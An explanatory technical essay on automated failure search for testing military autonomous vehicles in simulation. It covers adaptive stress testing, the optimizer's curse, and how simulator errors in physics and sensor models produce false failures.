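# Telling genuine failures from simulator artifacts in the automated testing of military autonomous systems

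## How automated failure search works and what it can get wrong

Automated failure search tests autonomous vehicles, aircraft and weapons in simulation. An optimizing program changes the simulated conditions, such as the weather, sensor noise or the movements of other people, and looks for a combination that makes the autonomy software violate a requirement. The system under test is the software, with or without the vehicle that carries it. Testers use search because a mature system seldom fails, so random sampling can take a very large number of runs to produce one failure. But a simulation is a simplified copy of the world, and some of the failures that a search finds are caused by the simplifications. Engineers can waste time on the test range pursuing these failures, or get so used to dismissing them that they dismiss a real one.

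An army might want an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry supplies. In simulation, the vehicle drives at 25 miles per hour along a village road, toward a spot where a pedestrian is about to cross. A search program controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the size of the sensors' errors in measuring the pedestrian's position and speed. After several thousand runs, the vehicle hits the pedestrian, and the tester has to decide what can be concluded from the collision.

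A logged collision shows only that the software did not prevent it in this simulator, with this sequence of disturbances. The log would show a collision if the planner had a flaw that would kill someone in a real village, but also if the simulated brakes were weaker than the real ones, the pedestrian turned faster than any person can, or the vehicle was already standing still when the pedestrian walked into it.

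The example is invented but close to a crosswalk test for a civilian car in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019). Most published measurements come from civilian work of this kind. There is some military work on similar problems, such as *Adversarial Scene Generation for Virtual Validation of Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles* (Sender, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022), which had a co-author at the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. How far the civilian results apply to military systems is an open question. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, assumes civilian methods are relevant and examines what engineers must add before anyone can trust them against a deliberate adversary.

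### The search loop

*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri et al., 2024) defines a simulated test by its subject, its environment, the subject's task, and an oracle, the rule that labels the run as pass or fail. A failure search usually varies the environment and holds the other three fixed.

The tester first chooses which parameters the program may change and within what limits. In the crosswalk test, the program sets six numbers per pedestrian at every time step, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for the errors in measured position and velocity. A run of 100 steps with one pedestrian therefore has 600 numbers to set, far too many to try every combination.

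The simulator then plays the run in steps. At each step, it moves the pedestrian, adds the chosen errors to the measurements, and passes the results through a tracker (a filter that smooths noisy readings) to the driving software. The software receives no other information about the world. It picks an acceleration, and the simulator moves the vehicle accordingly.

When the run ends, the program computes a safety margin, which measures how far the run was from failing. For the supply vehicle, this could be the closest distance to the pedestrian minus the required clearance, so a negative value is a failure. The margin guides the search, since a run with a margin of one metre is a better place to look further than a run with a margin of twenty.

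The oracle is the rule that labels a test run as a failure or not. For aircraft, the rule can be quite precise. A common one counts a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. For a ground vehicle among people, acceptable behaviour is harder to define, and Birchler and colleagues caution that numerical safety metrics do not always match human judgements of safety.

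Finally, the optimizer uses the results so far to pick new parameters, and the loop repeats until the computing budget runs out. Some optimizers simply search for parameters that lower the margin, while others fit a statistical model to past runs or train a neural network to choose the disturbances. No step of the loop compares the simulator with the real world, and each run that the oracle labels a failure is only a candidate failure until someone diagnoses it.

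### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a widely used form of failure search. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to systems at sea.

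In many settings, a failure is almost always reachable. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driver, human or automated, could avoid it. A tester learns very little from finding that a collision is possible, so Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure instead.

The search is set up as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. Here the agent is the vehicle's adversary, and its actions are disturbances such as the pedestrian's next acceleration or the next sensor error. Reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and reward, then finds the disturbances that earn the most reward.

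Write *s*ₜ for the state at step *t*, *x*ₜ for the disturbance, and *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) for the probability density that the tester's model assigns to that disturbance in that state. The goal is the sequence of disturbances that makes the product

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁)

as large as possible, on condition that the final state *s*ₙ is a failure. The reward has three cases:

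- while the run continues, each step earns log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ);
- a run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus, which may be zero;
- a run that ends without one pays a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed, or simply a very large constant.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable. The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large enough that every failing run scores higher than every run that doesn't fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes this as a general method, in which the user may add hints such as the final distance between car and pedestrian.

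The crosswalk test shows the relative sizes of the penalties. A run without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the final distance in metres between car and pedestrian. Each step also loses log(1 + *M*), which replaces the log-probability. *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an action lies from the expected one relative to the normal spread. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 metres away scores −13,000 before the small penalties for each step. A 50-step run that ends in a collision after wild disturbances, with *M* at 10 throughout, scores about −120. The same collision reached with mild disturbances, with *M* at 2, scores about −55. The search therefore favours even a collision caused by wild disturbances over any miss, and then looks for milder disturbances that still cause a collision.

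The most likely failure is the one that needs the least unusual behaviour from the world, according to the tester's probability model. For the supply vehicle, a failure in which a pedestrian walks at a nearly steady pace while the sensor errs slightly is more likely than one in which a pedestrian leaps into the road. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer want to find the most likely failure because it shows engineers a way in which the system fails, and because its likelihood is an upper limit for every other failure path. That limit holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn in the same paper that the search can settle on a local one. The limit also applies only to single paths, so many unlikely paths can still add up to a substantial chance of failure.

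The results also depend on the probability model. In the crosswalk test, the pedestrian's acceleration follows a bell curve centred on zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues acknowledge that a real person's movements could depend on where the vehicle is and whether the person is paying attention. The model also covers only disturbances, so the reward doesn't penalize the search for exploiting errors in the simulator itself, such as brakes that are too weak. A program that keeps the worst of thousands of runs will tend to keep those in which such errors helped cause the failure.

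The ACAS X software came as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see, so Lee and colleagues had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. This helps with diagnosis because the list of seeds is enough to reproduce a failure, provided that all the randomness comes from those seeds.

### Possible verdicts on a candidate

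Sorting candidates, and choosing which to investigate first, is called triage. A candidate can receive one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | The supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | The real system would commit the same violation in conditions it could meet in service | The planner ignores people until they step onto the road, then brakes too late |
| Simulator artifact | An error in the simulation produced the failure | The simulated brakes respond half a second later than the real ones |
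| Invalid scenario | The situation could not occur, or lies outside the conditions that the system has to handle | The pedestrian reverses direction at full speed in a tenth of a second |
| Wrong oracle | The behaviour was acceptable and the pass/fail rule needs correcting | The vehicle has stopped and the pedestrian walks into it |
| Undecided | The evidence does not yet settle the matter | Nobody has measured how fast the real brakes respond |

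The verdict determines whether the software developers, the simulator's maintainers, or the testers who set the search limits and wrote the oracle need to fix the problem. Papers also call an artifact a "spurious failure". *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses that term for failures that occur only because a low-fidelity simulator is inaccurate, and tries to eliminate them by adapting each candidate failure to a higher-fidelity simulator.

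The planner flaw in the table's first row comes from the crosswalk test. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues gave their car a driving model that they knew was unsafe because it ignored pedestrians outside the road, and the search found failures caused by this flaw. They could recognize the flaw in the results because they had put it there themselves, but a test team with a contractor's sealed software would not have that knowledge.

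The oracle was too broad in a later version of the same test. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, trained a search on the rule that any collision is a failure, drew 1,000 action sequences from it, and kept those that ended in a collision. In the most common type of collision, the vehicle was not at fault. In one example, the vehicle slowed as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side. They then changed the rule so that a collision counted only if the vehicle had responded improperly, under a formal set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for more than a set fraction of the run. With the new rule, the vehicle had behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the time steps.

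That is a clear improvement, but it does not settle which of the new collisions are genuine. In the example that Corso and colleagues present as plainly the car's fault, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise that the search injected. The failure is genuine if a real sensor can err by that much for that long; otherwise it is an artifact of the noise model, and the better oracle does not help decide which. The right oracle also depends on the mission. A civilian car that stands still while someone walks into it has done nothing wrong, but the same run could be a genuine failure for a military vehicle loaded with munitions, which might have to keep its distance even from a person who approaches it.

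### Fidelity and accreditation

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the sensing, motion and interactions that matter to the test. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer reserve "high-fidelity" for simulators with complex models of sensors and dynamics that run the full autonomy software. In their experiments, the lower-fidelity simulators differed in ordinary ways, such as using a time step of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, rounding positions and speeds to one decimal place, or switching off a tracker to save time. Higher fidelity takes more computation, and the US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) states that a model can only approximate the actual system, whatever the investment. The department therefore requires verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks whether the programmers implemented the model correctly,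 and validation checks whether the model accurately represents the real system. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for one stated use. In operational testing, a simulator with an earlier accreditation must go through the process again for each new use. For example, accreditation for predicting stopping distances on dry asphalt does not cover a collision that a search finds on wet gravel.

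### Automated search in US military testing

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, includes "automated outlier search and boundary testing" among its recommended methods. Outlier search picks out runs that deviate strongly from the usual pattern. Boundary testing looks for regions where a model's output changes rapidly, which helps testers map where a system operates safely and choose where to focus real-world tests. The guidebook lists as a limitation that the method "requires sufficiently representative models and simulations", but gives no threshold there for what is sufficient. Its chapter on simulation warns against overreliance on simulated results and treats simulation as a complement to live testing. The guidebook also mentions, in a single line about the related method of failure path testing,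 that testers may encounter false alarms and may miss real failure points.

Automated search tends to use cruder models because they take less computation to run. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at the Air Force Research Laboratory, places adaptive stress testing in the low-fidelity stage. More detailed simulation follows, then tests on the flight processor, and then tests on physical sensors and actuators. This order is efficient, but it also means that candidate failures first appear where the modelling errors are largest.

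The guidebook names the Range Adversarial Planning Tool among the tools for boundary testing. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it and installed it at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. Test designers describe the possible states of the environment, the mission and the vehicle. An optimizer picks scenarios from these possibilities, a simulator runs them with the actual autonomy software, and the optimizer uses the results to pick the next scenarios.

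Mullins and colleagues use the example of a simulated undersea vehicle that must cross a 2-kilometre area to a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. The area contains three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side, and the search varies their east and north positions, six numbers in all. Each run gets two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for returning safely. They deliberately made the vehicle's decision software naive so that there would be boundaries to find.

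The optimizer fits the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untried points and how uncertain each estimate is. It then favours points where the estimated score changes steeply and where little is yet known. Limiting the number of runs matters because one simulated mission can last hours, and some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time. On a mathematical test function with sharp edges, the method covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs that an evenly spread sample needed. A clustering program then groups the runs by outcome and picks out those close to a run with a different outcome.

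The tool produces a map of the boundaries between passing and failing, and a ranked list of scenarios for live tests, of which a range can run very few. It does not identify which simulated failures are genuine. Scenarios near a boundary are the most sensitive to small modelling errors. If the simulated sonar detects obstacles slightly too late, the simulated boundary will be offset from the real one, and a scenario that failed in simulation may pass in the water. The team could then conclude that the failure was a simulator artifact, even though the real vehicle would still fail if one obstacle were a few metres further over.

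## Why optimization favours the simulator's errors

A simulated safety margin never exactly matches the real system's margin. In runs picked at random, the simulator's overestimates and underestimates may roughly cancel out. But a failure search keeps the runs with the lowest simulated margins, and in those runs the simulator tends to underestimate the margin more than in ordinary runs, even if it is right on average.

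### Splitting the margin into truth and error

Write *g* for the simulated margin of a run, *f* for the margin that the real system would have had in the same conditions, and *e* for the simulator's error, so that

*g* = *f* + *e*.

The tester sees only *g*. When *e* is negative, the run looks more dangerous than it is.

Suppose that, across all the scenarios the search could try, the supply vehicle's true margin has a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the simulator's error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and that the error is independent of the true margin. Variances of independent quantities add, so the simulated margins have a variance of 9 + 4 = 13.

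Now the search returns a run with *g* = −1 metre. This is 11 metres below the average, and under these assumptions the expected shortfall divides between *f* and *e* in proportion to their variances, with 9/13 for the true margin and 4/13 for the error. The expected true margin is

10 − (9/13) × 11 ≈ +2.4 metres,

and the expected error is −3.4 metres. The true margin could still lie on either side of 2.4, with a standard deviation of √(9 × 4/13) ≈ 1.7 metres. It falls below zero with a probability of 7.6%, which is the chance that the failure is genuine. With a better simulator, whose error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the expected true margin for the same reading is +0.1 metres and the chance is about 46%.

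Random sampling from the first simulator would produce a simulated failure about once in 360 runs and a true failure about once in 2,300. Only about a tenth of the simulated failures would be genuine, and about 36% of the true failures would go unnoticed because their simulated margin would be positive. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses the terms "false alarms" and "false confidence" for these two kinds of error.

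More runs do not remove the effect. The lowest simulated margin in 1,000 random runs averages about −1.7 metres, and the true margin of that run averages +1.9. With 10,000 runs, the lowest simulated margin averages −3.9 metres and its true margin +0.4, so the run that looks worst in simulation is still, on average, one the real vehicle would pass. An optimizer reaches such margins in fewer runs, and because many simulator errors are repeatable, it can search towards larger ones. If a slightly faster pedestrian lowers *g*, the optimizer tries an even faster one, whether the change lowered the true margin or only made the error worse.

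These figures assume independence, which is doubtful because a vehicle near failure is often skidding or braking hard, and such motion is difficult to simulate. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, make this point about walking robots, where small inaccuracies matter more the less stable the gait is. If the simulator's error does grow near failure, a team that measures it on routine runs will underestimate it for the candidates. The figures also depend on a prior, the distribution of true margins assumed before the run. The mean true margin is not well known for a new vehicle, and if it were 6 metres instead of 10, the 7.6% would become 24%.

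### When a few errors are very large

With normally distributed errors, a lower simulated margin is stronger evidence of a genuine failure. This rule can fail for physics simulators, which advance in small time steps. When two bodies overlap at the end of a step, the simulator applies a force to push them apart, and if the overlap is large, the force can throw the vehicle across the road. These events are rare, but they produce far larger errors than a normal curve fitted to the other runs would allow, so the error distribution is called heavy-tailed.

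The last column of the table shows the better simulator with blow-ups added. One run in a thousand contains a blow-up, and the error in those runs has a standard deviation of 20 metres. The true margins are unchanged. The vehicle's required clearance is more than 6 metres, so all these margins are physically possible.

| Simulated margin | Chance genuine, error s.d. 2 m | Chance genuine, error s.d. 1 m | Chance genuine, error s.d. 1 m with rare blow-ups |
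|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m | 8% | 46% | 43% |
| −2 m | 15% | 80% | 68% |
| −3 m | 27% | 96% | 60% |
| −4 m | 43% | over 99% | 31% |
| −5 m | 59% | over 99% | 10% |
| −6 m | 74% | over 99% | 2% |

Without blow-ups, a reading of −6 metres from the better simulator would almost certainly be genuine. But producing that reading without a blow-up would require a true margin of about −4.4 metres, and true margins that low are so rare that even a one-in-a-thousand blow-up is a much more probable explanation. A team that checks its worst candidates first would therefore start with the least credible ones. Searching for boundaries instead of low margins gives no protection. The optimizer in the Navy's Range Adversarial Planning Tool looks for places where the score changes steeply, and a blow-up also creates a steep change.

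This result does not justify dismissing extreme candidates without examining them. It depends on how often blow-ups occur. If the team can detect blow-ups in the log and remove them, the third column applies again.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the same effect from choosing between investments or projects. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. A failure search does the opposite. It picks the run with the lowest estimated safety, which is on average safer than it looks.

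In Smith and Winkler's (2006) simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. If the options differ in value, the expected disappointment is smaller because the best one is easier to identify, but it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper stated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

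Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not need normal errors. Turned round for failure search, it compares two runs. Run *a* has the lowest simulated margin, and run *b* has the lowest true margin. Then

*g*(*a*) − *f*(*a*) ≤ *g*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) ≤ *g*(*b*) − *f*(*b*).

The left inequality holds because no run has a lower true margin than *b*, and the right one because no run has a lower simulated margin than *a*. The two ends of the chain are the simulator's errors in *a* and *b*. The true margins alone determine which run is *b*, so if the errors average zero whatever the true margins are, the error in *b* averages zero. The error in *a*, the run the search returns, therefore averages zero or less.

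The curse is weaker when the runs share their errors. If the simulated brakes are too weak by the same amount in every run, and this lowers all margins about equally, the search has no runs with unusually large errors to select. But the error then no longer averages zero, so the simulator will produce artifacts even under random sampling.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards a prior, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The +2.4 metres above was adjusted this way. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. In failure search, the spread of *e* has to come from comparing simulated runs with real ones, and a test team will usually have the fewest real runs close to failure, where it needs them most. The adjusted figure is still useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on the assumed error. If a plausible change in that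 error moves the chance of a genuine failure from 8% to 46%, the simulated margin alone is not enough to decide whether the failure is genuine.

### Why a likelihood term does not cure this

The likelihood reward in adaptive stress testing steers the search away from very unusual disturbances, but it does not penalize simulator errors and can even favour them.

The crosswalk test applies a penalty of log(1 + *M*) at each step, where *M* measures how unusual the disturbance is. If a genuine collision needs 50 steps with *M* at 3, its total penalty is about 69. In another run, the vehicle might hit the pedestrian only because the simulated tyres lose grip too early. If that collision needs 50 steps with *M* at only 1, its penalty is about 35, and the search ranks the artifact first. The likelihood term makes matters worse in this case, because the simulator's error replaces disturbances that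 would have been penalised but is not penalised itself.

The tester wants to maximize the probability of the disturbances multiplied by the probability that the failure is genuine, given those disturbances. Adaptive stress testing calculates only the first factor. When Koren and colleagues adapt a candidate failure to a higher-fidelity simulator, they retrain the search there, starting near the end of the failing run and moving the starting point back towards the beginning. If five moves in a row produce no failure, they reject the candidate.

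### Optimizers that exploited simulator bugs

Optimizers have exploited errors in simulators in many documented cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms generate many designs, keep those with the best scores and vary them to make the next generation.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which calculates each step by assuming the current rate of change will hold until the next step. This worked for ordinary motion, but errors built up when something moved fast. Evolution produced creatures that twitched small body parts rapidly and used the energy from these errors to speed through the water. When he evolved creatures to jump, some knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered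 a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

A later simulator for soft robots saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. With the longer steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected contact, and the force that pushed the cells back out propelled the robots.

An army's vehicle simulator could contain faults like these. A search that controls a pedestrian's path, or where rocks sit on a track, can find the one contact angle that the collision code handles badly. Repairs may not end the problem. When William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, and the next search found another arrangement that broke a different physical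 law.

The anecdotes do not show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The optimizers in them were also looking for good designs, while a failure search looks for bad outcomes, which changes the bugs each one finds. For example, the collection describes how Robert Feldt used evolution in 1997 to design control software for the cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He got nearly perfect scores almost at once. Some of the solutions created forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

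If a tester had run a failure search on the same simulator, the overflow would have had the opposite effect. The landings with the most destructive forces would have received excellent safety margins, making *e* strongly positive, and the optimizer would have moved away from them. A failure search exposes the simulator's pessimistic errors, because they appear as strange failures that someone has to explain, but it does not expose the optimistic errors, which hide genuine failures. A team that has repaired every artifact its searches found may still have a simulator full of optimistic errors.

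### Noise on unreliable features

Researchers in evolutionary robotics met this problem early, because they wanted to evolve controllers in simulation and run them on real robots. One remedy is to add random noise to the parts of the simulation they do not trust.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise a simulator should include. They evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot, either to avoid obstacles or to move towards a lamp, in a simulator with no noise, the noise measured on the real robot, or double that amount. They made five evolutionary runs for each combination of task and noise level and scored, by eye and out of ten, how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For the lamp, they were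 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The samples are small and the scoring subjective, but the match was closest with the measured noise in both tasks.

Without simulated noise, one evolved controller drove around the arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which the real robot could not do. With too much noise, a controller could evolve to depend on it. One moved towards the lamp only when noise pushed both of its light readings above a threshold at the same moment. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

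For failure search, the equivalent is to run each scenario several times with different values for uncertain simulator parameters, such as tyre friction or brake delay, and use the average margin. A program separate from the optimizer must draw these values, or the optimizer can exploit them too. If the simulator's error came entirely from these parameters, and the errors in four repeats were independent and centred on zero, averaging would reduce the error's standard deviation from 2 metres to 1 metre. A scenario with an average margin of −1 metre would then have a 46% chance of being a genuine failure, instead of 7.6%.

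That is a large gain for four times the computation, but it applies only to the part of the error that the noise covers. Varying the friction of dry ground will not make up for a simulator's lack of a mud model. Mouret and colleagues also object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing which features to make noisy and by how much. Averaging can also hide a genuine failure that happens only in a narrow range of conditions. If the vehicle slides into people only on wet gravel, its average score over many surfaces may still be well above zero. The tester should therefore keep the individual results and check which friction values caused the failures and whether the real ground can have those values.

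Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) took the idea further by evolving walking for an eight-legged robot in what Jakobi called a minimal simulation. It modelled only the interactions that successful walking needs and randomized the rest, so that no controller could rely on them. Legs do not collide when the robot walks properly, so the simulation did not need to model collisions between them. The evolved controllers worked on the real robot, but the simulation was accurate only while the robot was succeeding. Jakobi wrote that it fell "woefully short" of reality otherwise. Such a simulator is badly suited to failure search, which concentrates on the behaviour it leaves out. A test team that inherits a simulator from the developers of the autonomy software needs to know whether the simulator was built to be accurate when things go wrong.

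### Penalizing solutions that transfer badly

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tried to make the optimizer avoid areas where the simulator is wrong. Their robot had four legs, eight motors and a gait set by two parameters. When they optimized the gait in simulation alone, the best solutions covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in simulation, but only 411 on the real robot. They then mapped gait performance with 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one had a single important peak, which overlapped a small part of one of the four. In the overlap, the simulated and real gaits looked much alike.

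Their transferability approach uses a few real trials to learn where the simulator can be trusted. In outline:

1. The team runs a few gaits on the real robot and measures how far each real trajectory departs from the simulated one.
2. A regression program learns to predict this mismatch from features of the simulated run, such as the distance covered and the robot's average height.
3. The optimizer looks for gaits that both travel far in simulation and have a low predicted mismatch.
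4. Every 20 generations, the team tries one more gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the others, and updates the prediction.

With about ten real trials, this method produced gaits that performed about equally well in simulation and reality. On the real robot, they performed better than gaits from any of the other methods compared. The method did not find the best gait available, which would have covered about 1,500 millimetres on the real robot, but this hardly matters to a designer, who needs only one good gait.

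Using the same penalty in failure search is riskier, because any area the optimizer avoids may contain failures that nobody will then look for. The simulator's predictions are likely to be worst for skidding, contact and loss of balance, which also cause trouble for real vehicles. The penalty also ignores the direction of the error. If the simulator gives a margin of −1 metre and the true margin is −6 metres, the 5-metre mismatch brings a heavy penalty, although the failure is genuine and worse than the simulator showed. The search would discard it along with the artifacts.

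Testers can also use a prediction of whether two simulators will agree to choose which one to run. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on civilian driving scenarios run in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. For each new scenario, the classifier estimates the probability that the two would agree on pass or fail. If that probability is high enough, the scenario runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues send doubtful cases to the detailed simulator instead of avoiding them because they consider a failure that only the detailed simulator shows to be more critical than a spurious failure in the fast one. On average, their method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used that simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The advantage disappeared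 when they replaced the classifier with a random choice of simulator.

This approach suits military failure search better than the penalty, because it responds to distrust of the simulator by examining the scenario more closely. But the classifier learns from scenarios sampled across the whole search range, and a search may end up in regions with few samples. The classifier also predicts whether two simulators will agree, and both may leave out the same thing. If neither models dust on a camera lens, they will agree that the vehicle passes, and the scenario will run in the fast simulator with no reason for anyone to doubt the result.

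## Where false failures come from

In a simulated test, a physics engine moves the bodies, sensor models produce the measurements, connecting software carries messages and keeps time, a scenario generator places the other actors, and an oracle labels the result. An error in any of these can produce a failure that would not occur in the real system, and most such errors leave a recognizable trace in the log.

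*DriveFuzz* (2022) searched for failures in two civilian driving systems, Autoware and Behavior Agent, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. It replayed the recorded runs and traced the misbehaviour to 34 bugs. Three of these were in CARLA itself, although they first appeared as misbehaviour by the car. One bug can cause any number of failed runs, so the share of candidate failures that were artifacts can't be calculated from these counts.

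### Physics

A physics engine calculates positions and velocities at fixed intervals. Long time steps can create false failures by causing the blow-ups described earlier or by letting a vehicle's wheel drop through the deck of a bridge. They can also hide collisions. A drone 30 centimetres long, flying at 25 miles per hour, moves 1.1 metres in a step of 0.1 seconds, so it can be in front of a fence post at one step and beyond it at the next without the engine registering a contact. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it moves only 11 centimetres at a time. A quick check is to halve the step and run the contact again. If the failure depends on the step length, it is probably an artifact.

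Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, found an error of this type in Brax, Google's physics engine, which checked for contact only at the end of each step. They used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and checking each result against a rule. One rule, from mechanics, was that without friction or chaotic motion, two different starting states under the same forces cannot lead to the same final state. A second rule tested the engines' gradients, the derivatives an optimizer uses to decide how to change an input. The team ran 10,000 inputs on each of eight combinations of engine and scene, and 5,932 of the 80,000 broke a rule.

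That figure overstates the danger to failure search. In at least six of the eight combinations, gradient errors outnumbered motion errors, and black-box search never uses gradients. Another 341 of the inputs showed no obviously wrong pattern and may be false alarms. The rules also apply only without friction, so the experiment did not test how well the engines model tyres on gravel.

One of the motion errors, however, would matter a great deal. When several objects collided at the same instant in Nimble, a physics engine from Stanford, the program applied each impulse twice, so velocities changed twice as much as they should have. A ground vehicle that struck two rocks at once could be thrown into a pedestrian. In the log, total momentum would jump within a single time step. Moving one rock a few centimetres, so that the vehicle no longer hit both at once, would remove the jump.

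Random inputs seldom trigger such a fault because it needs several contacts at once. When Xiao and colleagues used earlier results to guide the choice of inputs, they found 13% to 195% more errors from the same number of inputs, with the largest gains on Brax and Nimble. Their search deliberately targeted engine bugs, but a failure search that rewards violent collisions may steer tests toward the same conditions.

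Testers cannot rely on watching the video to catch these faults. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 500 clips of physics failures from video games by type. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, made up 40%, and collision-detection failures made up 13.2%. Most of the clips came from videos that players had posted online, so these shares reflect which failures people notice. The study's best automated detector, built on a 2024 model, told faulty clips from normal ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

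Wrong friction would probably not appear in such a collection, because the motion looks normal. On level ground with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the supply vehicle needs 9.1 metres to brake to a stop from 25 miles per hour. If the simulator uses 0.5, the vehicle needs 12.7 metres and hits a pedestrian standing in the extra 3.6 metres. The log shows no sudden jumps, only a deceleration that levels off at 4.9 metres per second squared instead of 6.9 in every run. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 82 robotics developers, quotes one whose simulator had no tyre model and so misrepresented cornering and braking at higher speeds. Similarly, wrong drag or lift makes an aircraft respond too weakly or too strongly to the same command each time. The quickest check is to compare one simulated braking or turning manoeuvre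 with test-range data for the same surface or airspeed.

### Sensors

Simulated sensor data is usually too clean. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists effects that simulated depth images often omit, including quantization noise, the blind areas beside an object's edge, and interference from ambient light. For lidar, the missing effects include the spreading of the laser beam and the way the return depends on a surface's material and angle.

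Most of these omissions make the system's task easier and so hide failures, but some make it harder. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart leaves gaps of 17 centimetres at 50 metres. If the simulator treats each beam as a line with no width, a post 5 centimetres thick can stand between two beams and return nothing. A real beam can be more than 10 centimetres wide at that distance and would often hit the post. In the log, the post disappears and reappears as the vehicle approaches, although nothing blocks the view.

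Simulated noise can also have the wrong pattern over time. Suppose the simulator draws a new position error every 0.1 seconds, independent of the previous one, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A speed calculated from two successive positions then has an error with a standard deviation of 4.2 metres per second, so a pedestrian who is standing still can appear to run. A tracker smooths out part of this error, but the rest may make the vehicle swerve. Many real sensor errors drift slowly, so they nearly cancel when the software subtracts one position from the next. The tester can check for this problem by comparing how strongly successive errors are correlated in the simulator and in recorded data.

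Modelling errors as independent when they aren't can also hide a genuine failure. Adaptive stress testing would then give a very low likelihood to a sequence of fifty errors in the same direction, though a steady satellite-navigation offset between tall buildings could produce that sequence on a real vehicle.

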